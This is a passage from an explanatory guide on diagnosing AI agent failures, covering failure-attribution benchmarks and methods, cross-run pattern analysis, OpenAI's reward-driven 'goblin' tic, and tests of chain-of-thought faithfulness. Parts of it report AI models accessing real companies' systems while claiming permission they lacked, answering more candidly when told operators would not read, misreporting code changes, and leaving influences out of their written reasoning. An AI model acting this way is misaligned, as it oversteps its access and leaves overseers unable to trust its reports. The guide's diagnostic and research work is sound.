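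*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different target, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In the kettle case this is also step 3. The two definitions can pick out different steps when an agent recovers from an early mistake. In one Who&When run, the benchmark labels a web-browsing agent's failure as the error, but the coordinating agent worked around it by switching to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system made up a file path. The database method in *Structural Baselines* would choose step 8 for the kettle, because until then the shop could still have kept its money. That answer is less useful for finding the cause but more useful for deciding where to put a check.

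Chance complicates all of these definitions, because a rerun from the same step can succeed without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset called SymFail, on which unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of failures. If every failure had that chance of repairing itself, a developer who tried ten useless corrections, once each, would have a 51% chance of seeing at least one appear to work (1 − 0.931¹⁰). The fair test is to replay the run many times from the same step, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

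### When several errors have to be fixed together

The formula works only when correcting one step is enough to fix the run. Suppose the same customer had also asked the agent to change the address on another order, and the agent had typed the wrong house number. Correcting the date would fix only the refund, and the address would need a second correction. No single step satisfies the definition, so t* does not exist even though the run failed.

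Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, therefore define a decisive step set, the smallest set of steps whose combined correction would produce the expected result, with later steps free to adapt. In the example, it contains the misread date and the wrong house number. In their experiments they still predict a single step, because only one step is labelled in Who&When, so they have not tested the set version on it. They also warn that some failures may come from errors spread across many interacting steps, and that their approach could be less precise for these.

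Labelling a set of steps does not solve every case. Suppose the agent misreads the date and also finds an outdated help page with a 60-day limit. Correcting only one mistake would still give the customer the refund wrongly, because the true 47 days is within the outdated 60-day limit and the misread 17 days is within the correct 30-day limit. But correcting the conclusion at step 5 would save the run by itself. Both the original formula and the smallest set therefore identify step 5 and miss the two mistakes that led to the wrong conclusion, so a developer who trusted the label would work on the agent's arithmetic.

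Failures by omission are also hard to locate. If an agent never refunds a customer who qualifies, the trace may contain no harmful action. *Structural Baselines* assigns such failures to the point where the agent gives up, though this choice is more a convention than a finding.

Runs often contain more than one error. Barke and colleagues marked every error they could find in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. They found 295 errors, and 68% of the runs contained at least two. Many of these errors were consequences of earlier ones or had no effect on the result, so a search for the decisive error can return many wrong answers. For the same reason, the count does not show how often several errors need to be fixed together.

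### Asking a language model to find the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and can reach 130 steps. Experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were uncertain about 15–30% of their annotations, so an automated method that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong.

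The researchers tested three ways of using a language model to read the trace and judge where the failure began.

- All at once: the judge receives the whole log and names the agent and the step. It can see how the run ended, but it has to find one line in a long text.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log from the start, one step at a time, and stops at the first step it considers a decisive mistake. It has less to read at the beginning but cannot see what follows. At step 3 of the kettle run, nothing has yet suggested that the date is wrong.
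- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 130 steps takes about seven or eight decisions instead of up to 130, but one wrong decision early on rules out the right answer for good.

The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step where the run went wrong. The agent is easier to identify because there are only a few agents and each takes many steps, so a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

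Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues later reran the three methods on a random half of the benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the short runs, reading everything at once found the exact step in 14.8% of cases, going step by step in 20.6%, and binary search in 22.2%. These runs average 8.7 steps, so a random guess would be right at least 11% of the time. On the long runs, the figures were 6.9%, 13.8% and 4.6%. Binary search went from best to worst, perhaps because a long log gives the judge more chances to discard the half that contains the error.

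### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives a judge a list of specific violations to start from, so the judge doesn't have to find every inconsistency in a trace unaided. The software converts the trace to a standard format and then asks a language model to write constraints, which are conditions the run should satisfy. Some constraints come from the tool definitions and the company's policy and apply to the whole run, while others come from the task and what has happened so far. In one example, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a constraint that checked this number against a count of the options in the tool's response.

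Each constraint has a guard, which determines the steps it applies to, and an assertion, which those steps either satisfy or violate. Code checks the exact conditions, and a language model checks those that depend on meaning. Every violation goes into a log with its evidence. The judge then reads the trace and the log and picks the first step with enough evidence to explain the failure. It may overrule a violation it considers irrelevant.

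Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced the tool with a benchmark of 115 annotated failures and reported an improvement of 23.6 percentage points over direct prompting in locating the failed step. The benchmark now has 170 failures. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of them, with an average agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The results below are for the larger benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge.

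| Source of the failed runs | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, best AgentRx configuration |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail service (39 runs) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud incidents (42 runs) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks (44 runs) | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier benchmarks (45 runs) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The right-hand column favours AgentRx because it shows the best of several configurations for each row. On Flash, the best configuration used a checklist of failure types without any constraint violations. The gains are clearest on τ-bench, where a written policy and structured tools provide plenty to check. The gain is small on web and file tasks, which have fewer firm rules. The cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, costs about $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. That is still little compared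 with paying a human annotator for the 20 minutes or more they needed.

Constraints can also direct the judge to a symptom instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned the rest of its work on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. The block was real and well documented, so AgentRx identified it as the cause and missed the invented download. The same could happen in the kettle run. A constraint that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit would flag the refund at step 8, but only if whatever wrote the constraint read "03/04/2026" correctly.

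### Tracing an error back to its source

FALAT is designed to separate mistakes from their consequences. A language model first describes what a proper solution should involve, using the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It is not given the log of intermediate steps at this stage, because a model that starts from the log may accept the agents' false assumptions. It then summarises the log at three levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.

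Next, FALAT labels whether each later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it, introduces a new mistake or leads nowhere. In the kettle run, step 5 builds on step 3, so FALAT would trace the failure back to step 3. It keeps up to three candidate steps, checks whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer, and chooses the earliest that passes. Finally, it compares that step with the two steps on either side. The language model makes all these judgements from the text. FALAT never runs the agent again, so it only predicts what a correction would have done.

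*AgenTracer* trains a small model to read a trace and identify the agent and step responsible for the failure. Training needs many labelled failures, which *AgenTracer* produces automatically in two ways. Counterfactual replay starts from a failed run and corrects steps until one correction leads to success. Fault injection starts from a successful run and inserts a mistake. If the run then fails, the inserted step becomes the label.

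Rafi and colleagues compared these methods on all 184 runs in Who&When. They reran CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes and works backwards through it, and took the AgenTracer and plain-prompt results from earlier work.

| Method | Language model | Exact step, short runs (126) | Exact step, long runs (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
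| CHIEF | MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| AgenTracer | Its own trained model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Whole log in one prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Whole log in one prompt | GPT-4.1 | 21.9% | 3.4% |

FALAT's best scores, 46.0% and 29.1%, date from June 2026 and come from two different language models, so no single version achieved both. The benchmark has only 58 long runs, which gives the 29.1% score a margin of error of about 12 points either way. FALAT beat CHIEF with each model on both kinds of run, which is better evidence than any one score. Its lead over a plain prompt to Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain, because the two used different models.

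An approximate answer can still save time. On the long runs, FALAT's suggested step was within five steps of the labelled one in 49.1% of cases with DeepSeek V3.2 and 53.4% with MiniMax 2.5. Those runs average 52 steps, so a developer could read only the 11 steps centred on the suggestion, with about an even chance that they include the decisive error.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, feeds the trace to a small open-weight model and records the numbers the model computes internally for each step, instead of asking a model for a verdict. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the method learns what ordinary steps have in common and gives a high score to steps that lack it. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of a text draws on earlier parts, to pass some of each step's score back to the steps it depends on. For example, a strange retry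 at step 20 raises the score of the click at step 12 that led to it.

On a random half of Who&When, SOAP with the model Qwen3.5-9B found the exact step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones. ErrorProbe, the best prompting method in the comparison, reached 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. When SOAP did not pass scores backwards, its accuracy on short runs fell to 39.2%. SOAP does not learn from labelled steps, but the researchers used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings. A team tuning it on its own agent would also have to label some failures.

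### How accurate the current methods are

Stronger language models have raised the scores of plain prompting. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 was the best at naming the responsible agent, with 66.7% on short runs and 82.1% on long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs. A single long run would then change a score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the top models means little. These scores also cannot be compared with those of FALAT, which cover all 184 runs. A developer who gives a long trace to one of the best of these models should still expect the suggested step to be wrong more than half the time.

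Zheng and colleagues also studied why models do badly at finding the decisive step. They trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of small open-weight models. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short runs, while the best prompt was right on 14.3%. They conclude that the model holds information about the failure that its answers do not express. They raised the model's score to 30.2% by strengthening the link between the parts that attend to the failed step and the parts that write the answer.

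Some of the classifier's success may have another explanation. It trained on labelled steps from the same benchmark, and labels can follow patterns unrelated to the cause of the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an extreme case in a benchmark called ALFAgent, where the place at which the agent's written reasoning stops reveals the label. Judges trained on that benchmark scored 99.7–100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to find the gap in the text, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after that place. A new agent's runs have no such gap, so a trained judge's high score is weak evidence that it will work on them until someone tests it on failures from a different source.

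Better labels would help with this, but each way of making them has a drawback. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure, so the cause is known without relying on an annotator's opinion. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent would make by itself. Natural failures are more realistic, but people have to decide where each one began, and they are often unsure.

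Some judges can now investigate a run instead of only reading it. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which can run code and tests in a sandbox to decide whether an agent failed a programming benchmark task through its own fault or because the task was defective. With GPT-5.2 Codex and full access, its agreement with human annotators was 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the annotators themselves. Sandbox access helped some models more than others, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. Deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault is easier than finding one faulty step among a hundred, but developers often need to do it first.

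The most direct way to check a diagnosis is to make the correction it suggests and run the agent again. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2026 method called DoVer tests explanations of a failure this way. *ReplayRCA* scores a diagnosis by whether a change based on it repairs the run. A diagnosis can therefore score well even if it identifies a step after the original cause. In the kettle case, blocking the refund at step 8 would pass the test, as would correcting the date at step 3.

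The shop's developer can start with the easiest method, checking the trace against the refund policy, then use a strong model to pick out a few suspicious steps and read the inputs around each one. If step 3 looks likely, they can restore a copy of the order database and replay the run from that step 20 times unchanged and 20 times with "4 March 2026" in place of "03/04/2026". If late refunds are just as frequent with the new date format, the old format was not the cause, even if the model's explanation sounded convincing.

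## Finding the cause of a pattern across many runs

If the replays confirm that the date format caused the late refund, the developer has explained one run. But the agent can still fail in many other ways, and fixing them one at a time achieves little.

If an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task and has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, all 50 steps go right in 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, of runs. Making one step perfect would raise the success rate only to 0.99⁴⁹, or 61.1%, because the other 49 can still go wrong. Making ten steps perfect would raise it to 66.9%. Halving the error rate at every step instead would raise it to 77.8%.

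The calculation assumes that each step fails independently. In practice, many failures share a cause, so one repair can prevent many of them. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent with one mistake that accounted for 84% of its failed runs at the start of an experiment. The agent wrote formulas using a software library that stored them as text and never calculated the results. A developer who read the trace of one of these runs might have spotted the mistake, but would not have known how many other failures it explained.

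### Comparing groups of runs

A shared cause makes failures more common in some runs than in others. To find it, developers group the runs by one factor, such as the model version, the prompt, a tool or a user setting, and compare the failure rates. They then read a sample of the failures, form a hypothesis, and test it on all the runs, looking for any that contradict it.

Suppose the shop's logs for the past month contain 600 requests to refund orders past the 30-day limit, and the agent granted 32 of them. The developer reads ten of the 32 and notices that the agent often gives the wrong delivery date. If ambiguous dates are the cause, the agent should grant late refunds more often when the lookup tool returns a date that can be read two ways. A short script can sort all 600 requests by whether the date is ambiguous.

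| Date from the lookup tool | Late requests | Refunds granted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings, such as 03/04/2026 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| One possible reading, such as 03/14/2026 | 400 | 8 | 2% |

The difference supports the hypothesis, but the developer should also look at the exceptions. The eight refunds on orders with clear dates need another explanation. If all eight were for broken kettles, the instruction to settle complaints about faulty products in the first conversation is a likely cause. For most of the 176 orders with ambiguous dates and no refund, swapping the day and the month gives a date that is still too old or has not happened yet, so a misreading could not have made the order look eligible. Perhaps only 30 of the 200 orders with ambiguous dates would look eligible after a swap. If all 24 refunds are among those 30, the refund rate is 80% in that group and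 zero for the other 170, which is much stronger evidence than 12% against 2%.

This comparison is fairly clean because the day a kettle arrives has little to do with how its owner argues for a refund. Comparisons between settings or versions are often less clean, because users who choose the highest effort may bring harder tasks, and a company may release a new prompt on the same day as a new model. Comparing the same tasks in both groups helps, but to confirm the cause, the developer has to change only that factor and run the agent again.

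OpenAI's Codex team combined both kinds of evidence when users complained that the agent had got worse around the launch of a new model in September 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team modelled statistically how hourly user retention varied with the model, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day, the hardware and the user's subscription. Retention is a rough measure of quality because users also leave for unrelated reasons, such as lunch. Running the same evaluations on each type of hardware gave better evidence. Performance was slightly worse on some older machines, which the retention data partly supported, and OpenAI stopped using those machines.

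The team also noticed that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. This might be because sessions with several compactions are long and difficult, rather than because of compaction itself, and Tibo doesn't say whether the tasks were equally hard. The team also evaluated two months of prompt changes and tested web search, and found no harm from either. It found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, but the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large cause and attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller problems and changes in how people used the product.

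Developers can also group runs by result and look for behaviour that is more common in the failures. *Gym-Anything* (2026) does this for 2,981 runs of agents that operate ordinary software, of which 701 succeeded and 2,280 failed. A language model summarised each run, reduced the summaries to 15 patterns of behaviour, and then checked which patterns each run contained. This comparison does not show whether a pattern caused the failures. An agent that is already failing will often retry the same action, so frequent retries in failed runs may be a result of the trouble. Failed runs may also be longer, which gives every pattern more chances to appear, so it helps to count the share of steps that show a pattern as well as the share of runs. *Gym-Anything* reports both.

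Checking many factors also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer compares runs on 40 independent factors and accepts any difference that chance alone would produce at most 5% of the time. Even if none of them matters, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. After forming a hypothesis from a sample of runs, the developer should therefore test it on runs outside that sample.

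A team can diagnose some patterns without statistics. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a team can act at once if its transcripts show that the agent could not reach a tool. At the shop, a single traceback showing that the refund tool has no date check is enough reason to add the check.

### Proposing and testing hypotheses automatically

Hundreds of long traces take a person days to read and usually don't fit in a language model's context. Insights Generator, a system from the AI data company Scale AI, divides the work among several agents. The user supplies the traces and a question, such as why the agent that produced them fails. An orchestrator agent then sends out scout and investigator agents and writes the final report.

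Each scout reads a sample of traces, typically 50 to 200, and proposes hypotheses. Its instructions are to look broadly, including for silent failures and for steps that the agent should have taken but didn't. To find a missing step, which can't be searched for directly, the scout predicts what an agent would have written if it had taken the step. It then searches for similar text and compares the runs that contain it with those that don't.

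The orchestrator picks the most promising hypotheses and gives each to an investigator to test against the whole collection. A smaller, cheaper model reads every trace and answers the same question about each one. The answers form a new column in a table with one row per trace, and ordinary code compares that column between groups, such as passed and failed runs. In the shop's case, the column could hold the delivery date that the agent relied on, and the code would compare it with the date in the order database.

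The investigator marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. It is instructed not to generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 traces. The orchestrator can send out more scouts or investigators based on the results. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with a count of the traces it applies to, examples and, where possible, a suggested fix.

In the published tests, proposing ideas and testing them were only partly separate. The collections held between 236 and 296 traces, so a scout with a sample of 200 had already seen most of the runs an investigator would use to test its idea. Testing also depends on the budget. On two of the benchmarks, an analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average. On a third, with much longer traces, analyses capped at $10 or $25 ran out of money before any investigator started, so the reports contained only untested ideas.

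A confirmed finding may also describe a failure without identifying its cause. One benchmark in Insights Generator was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The paper reported that in 94 of the 112 runs that used Python and gave a wrong answer, the code ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly. Anyone can check the 112 against the records, but a language model decided which runs belonged in the 94. Code that models a problem incorrectly will also nearly always give a wrong answer, so the finding mostly describes the failure in more detail. The more useful part is that the agent checked its own work in 19 runs and never caught the error, because it tested whether its answer was consistent with the same incorrect model of the problem.

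### Whether the reports help engineers

Manglik and colleagues tested the reports with twelve professional software engineers who build agents. Each had an hour and a half to improve the harness of a spreadsheet agent. Six engineers, chosen at random, received a report from Insights Generator. The other six received one from the strongest alternative, a version of Claude Code that divided the analysis among several agents but had no shared table of results. The engineers did not know which system had written their report. They could use a coding assistant and test their changes on 50 practice tasks. They could edit the prompts and the control loop but could not change the model or give it more turns.

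The researchers then ran each engineer's harness three times on 100 tasks the engineers had not seen. The unmodified harness passed 27.0%. The engineers' harnesses averaged 43.2% with reports from the alternative system, a gain of 16.2 points, and 57.4% with reports from Insights Generator, a gain of 30.4 points. The difference between the groups is 14.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 24.8, p = 0.016) and stays significant when any one engineer is left out.

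The study had no group without a report, so the 30.4 points include whatever the engineers would have achieved without one. That could be a large part, since in a separate automated experiment in the paper, a coding agent greatly improved the spreadsheet harness with neither traces nor a report. Everyone in a group also read the same report, so the study compares two particular reports, and another pair from the same systems might have produced a different result. The reports were based on traces from GPT-5.2, but the researchers scored the modified harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6. This may have made the reports less useful than they would be in ordinary work, where developers study failures of the model their product uses.

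A second study used harder tasks from law, banking and consulting. Each group had eight engineers, who were given two hours each. Here the reports made almost no difference.

| Tasks | Engineers per group | Unmodified harness | Report from the alternative | Report from Insights Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Law, banking and consulting | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

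The gap between the groups in the second study could be chance (p = 0.053), and the one-point gain over the unmodified harness is one or two tasks out of 144. The 19.4% comes from a single test. Elsewhere in the paper, five tests of the unmodified harness on the same 144 tasks averaged 21.4%, higher than either group of engineers achieved.

Scale AI both developed and evaluated Insights Generator. When a language model compared pairs of reports, it preferred those from Insights Generator by wide margins. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also powered Insights Generator and the systems it was compared with. Insights Generator again came first when the researchers used GPT-5.4 as the judge, so a preference for the judge's own model family does not seem to explain the result. But both judges may give too little weight to whether findings are supported. When the researchers removed findings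 that an automated check rated as unsupported by the traces they cited, the judges preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 comparisons. Twelve human experts rated individual findings from the two systems almost equally, giving Insights Generator 4.25 out of 5 and the alternative 4.22. The spreadsheet study is therefore the best evidence that the reports are useful, but an independent group still needs to repeat it on other agents.

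Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, gives the developer more control over the method. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step. A query selects or counts runs with ordinary database commands, and a "reading" has a language model answer a question about each selected run. The developer can inspect the method before running it and examine the results of every step. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says that coding agents may misread data or cherry-pick examples when they analyse traces, and that these problems aren't visible in their finished reports. Manglik and colleagues did not test Docent, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

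Docent can also compare two models on the same tasks, which removes differences in difficulty. In 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes using it to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and the system prompt never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concludes that the time limit explains the lower score. But a model can also run out of time because it is stuck, so running both models again with more time would test this more directly.

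### Counting goblins

OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins that could only be found by comparing many responses. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and doesn't cause a test to fail. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

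The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a change in what users were asking about. A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI's account gives no starting rate, so the total may still be very small. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI grouped responses by the personality that the user had selected. Most of the goblins came from the few responses that used the Nerdy personality. To compare the two groups fairly, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

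- with the Nerdy personality: 66.7% of mentions / 2.5% of responses ≈ 26.7
- without it: 33.3% of mentions / 97.5% of responses ≈ 0.34

Responses with the personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without it (26.7 / 0.34). OpenAI took this as evidence that a general internet fashion for goblins was not the cause, since that should have spread more evenly.

Such a large ratio makes coincidence very unlikely, but it leaves at least three possible causes. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. The personality's system prompt may encourage such language, because it asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Or the model may have learned the habit when OpenAI trained it to adopt the personality. The first two causes don't easily explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from responses without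 the personality, or the growth from one model to the next.

### From the personality to the reward

OpenAI therefore looked at the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With help from Codex, the researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, so the subject matter could not explain a difference in score. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

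This is much closer to a cause than the traffic figures, because the reward directly determines what training reinforces. But it does not show that the word itself earned the higher score, since answers with a goblin in them may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer, but it reports no such test. The distinction may have made little difference to what the model learned, because training reinforces the whole answer, including any goblins that accompany the playfulness.

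The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it did not by itself explain goblins in other responses. The words spread almost as fast in training samples without that prompt, but OpenAI says only that this "suggests" the habit transferred from one setting to the other. Something else could also have raised both rates. A direct test would train two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without. OpenAI does not describe such a test, which would be very expensive for a large model.

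The company found a way the habit could have spread. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, some of those answers end up among the examples, and the next model becomes more likely to mention goblins whatever its personality. Researchers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Through the search, they also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. Most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

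OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop fits the earlier figures but is weak evidence of the reward's role. Even if the prompt alone had caused the excess, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds once the personality's users got responses with the ordinary rate of goblins. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, because it never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did without it.

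### What outsiders could find out

Outsiders lacked the reward scores, the fine-tuning data, and the unfinished versions of the model in which OpenAI watched the words spread. They also couldn't have calculated the 78-fold ratio for ChatGPT, because they don't see its traffic. An outsider with access to the personality could still have asked the same few hundred questions with and without it, and counted the mentions of goblins. Using the same questions would have ruled out differences in users' interests, but would not have separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training.

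The public first saw the remedy, an instruction OpenAI had added to Codex because GPT-5.5 was already in training. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quoted it from a prompt OpenAI had posted online. The instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who reasoned that developers keep such prompts short, so the model would probably talk about goblins a lot without the instruction.

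That was a reasonable inference about the behaviour, but the prompt gave no clue to the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected people's guesses from before OpenAI explained the cause. One was that feedback from human raters who loved goblin imagery had counted for too much in training. Another was that goblins gave the model a safe way to think about its own tendency to cheat. The guess about raters was closer, since the actual cause also involved a reward.

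The post's writer also spent about an hour trying to make OpenAI's models mention goblins, with and without the Codex prompt, and failed in simple exchanges of one question and one answer. But Arena, a service where people compare models, had published a chart from its own traffic showing that the words were becoming more common in newer GPT models. A developer who relied on the short tests would therefore have dismissed a real pattern. There may have been too few tests, or they may have lacked whatever triggers the words in longer work.

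The instruction also affected only the products that included it. Arena did not have it in its setup and saw GPT-5.5's habit at full strength. Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 in a different harness, OpenClaw, searched his chat logs and found that one of his agents had written "goblin" several times in a single day.

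## Checking the model's own explanation of what it did

An agent can explain its behaviour in seconds, while comparing hundreds of runs takes hours. The shop's developer can ask the agent why it refunded the kettle, or read the reasoning it wrote before it called the refund tool. Either may give the true cause, or a reason that had no effect on the refund but can look just as convincing.

### Asking the agent afterwards

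When a developer asks "Why did you do that?", the harness adds the question to the conversation and the model writes a new reply using only its context. If compaction has shortened the conversation, or the developer has pasted it into a new session without the encrypted reasoning, the model has less information than it had during the run.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did you refund an order that was past the limit?" implies that the refund was wrong, so the model is likely to reply with an apology and an excuse. "How many days had passed since delivery?" might get the answer "17", which is far more useful.

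Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) measured this effect while investigating Claude models that had acted on real companies' systems during tests. Researchers stopped the record of a run at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected many answers. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access a company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, which rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

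An agent's admission is no more reliable than a denial as evidence of what caused the behaviour. An agent may admit that it broke an instruction, as one did about its user's inbox, and still give the wrong reason.

Agents can also misreport what they did. In November 2026 the matchmaking company Keeper published a timeline drawn from Claude's work logs, staff messages and code history. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), Claude told an engineer on 22 October that members' skin-tone preferences would stay in the matching software. Hours later an agent fixing the code deleted them. When several agents share a job, the agent answering a question may not have done the work.

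Keeper's chief executive had also asked a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and it reported intentional sabotage. The request contained the accusation, so the model's answer is weak evidence of a motive. The timeline is more useful, although the same Google model summarised it and Anthropic disputes the wider claims of sabotage. According to the timeline, one helper agent labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another added skin tone half an hour later.

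### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads it when choosing what to do next. But the choice can also depend on something left out of the reasoning.

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by giving it a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Early tests of this kind, which *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, showed that models gave plausible reasons for their answers even when the researchers had influenced those answers by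 other means. Models trained to reason at length do better, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which such models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much this figure shows. A model might switch because of arguments it wrote down, even if the hint led it to look for them, and a model that mentions the professor might not have relied on him. Some models will also switch by chance. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier study that separates faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, from monitorability, which depends on whether a reader can find the key factors in the reasoning. A developer looking for a cause needs monitorability, because if the professor changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention him, the developer will look for the cause in the wrong place.

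Experiments show that an agent's written reasoning does affect its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the first part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action, and measured how likely the model was to choose each action. Across 396 such pairs, the action that matched the reasoning had an average probability of 60–67%, compared with 13–17% for the action that matched the prompt. So if a note that the kettle arrived on 3 April remains in the context, the shop's agent may well act on it even after someone corrects the tool result above it.

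How much written reasoning influences an agent's choice of action depends on the model. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this on 400 pairs of possible actions from ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases. After training to compare good and bad actions, the model followed it in 28.25%. The trained model chose correctly in 86.50% of cases when it wrote its own reasoning and in 80.75% when it wrote none, so it could make most of these choices without written reasoning.

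The reasoning a model writes is also only one of many versions it could have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses resampling to see how much a chosen sentence changes what follows. The researchers keep the text up to that sentence and have the model write the rest many times. In their experiments, hints that the model never mentioned had small effects that built up across the reasoning and persisted even after the researchers removed the hint, so a developer reading the reasoning may find no single sentence that shows the influence.

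### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its revision

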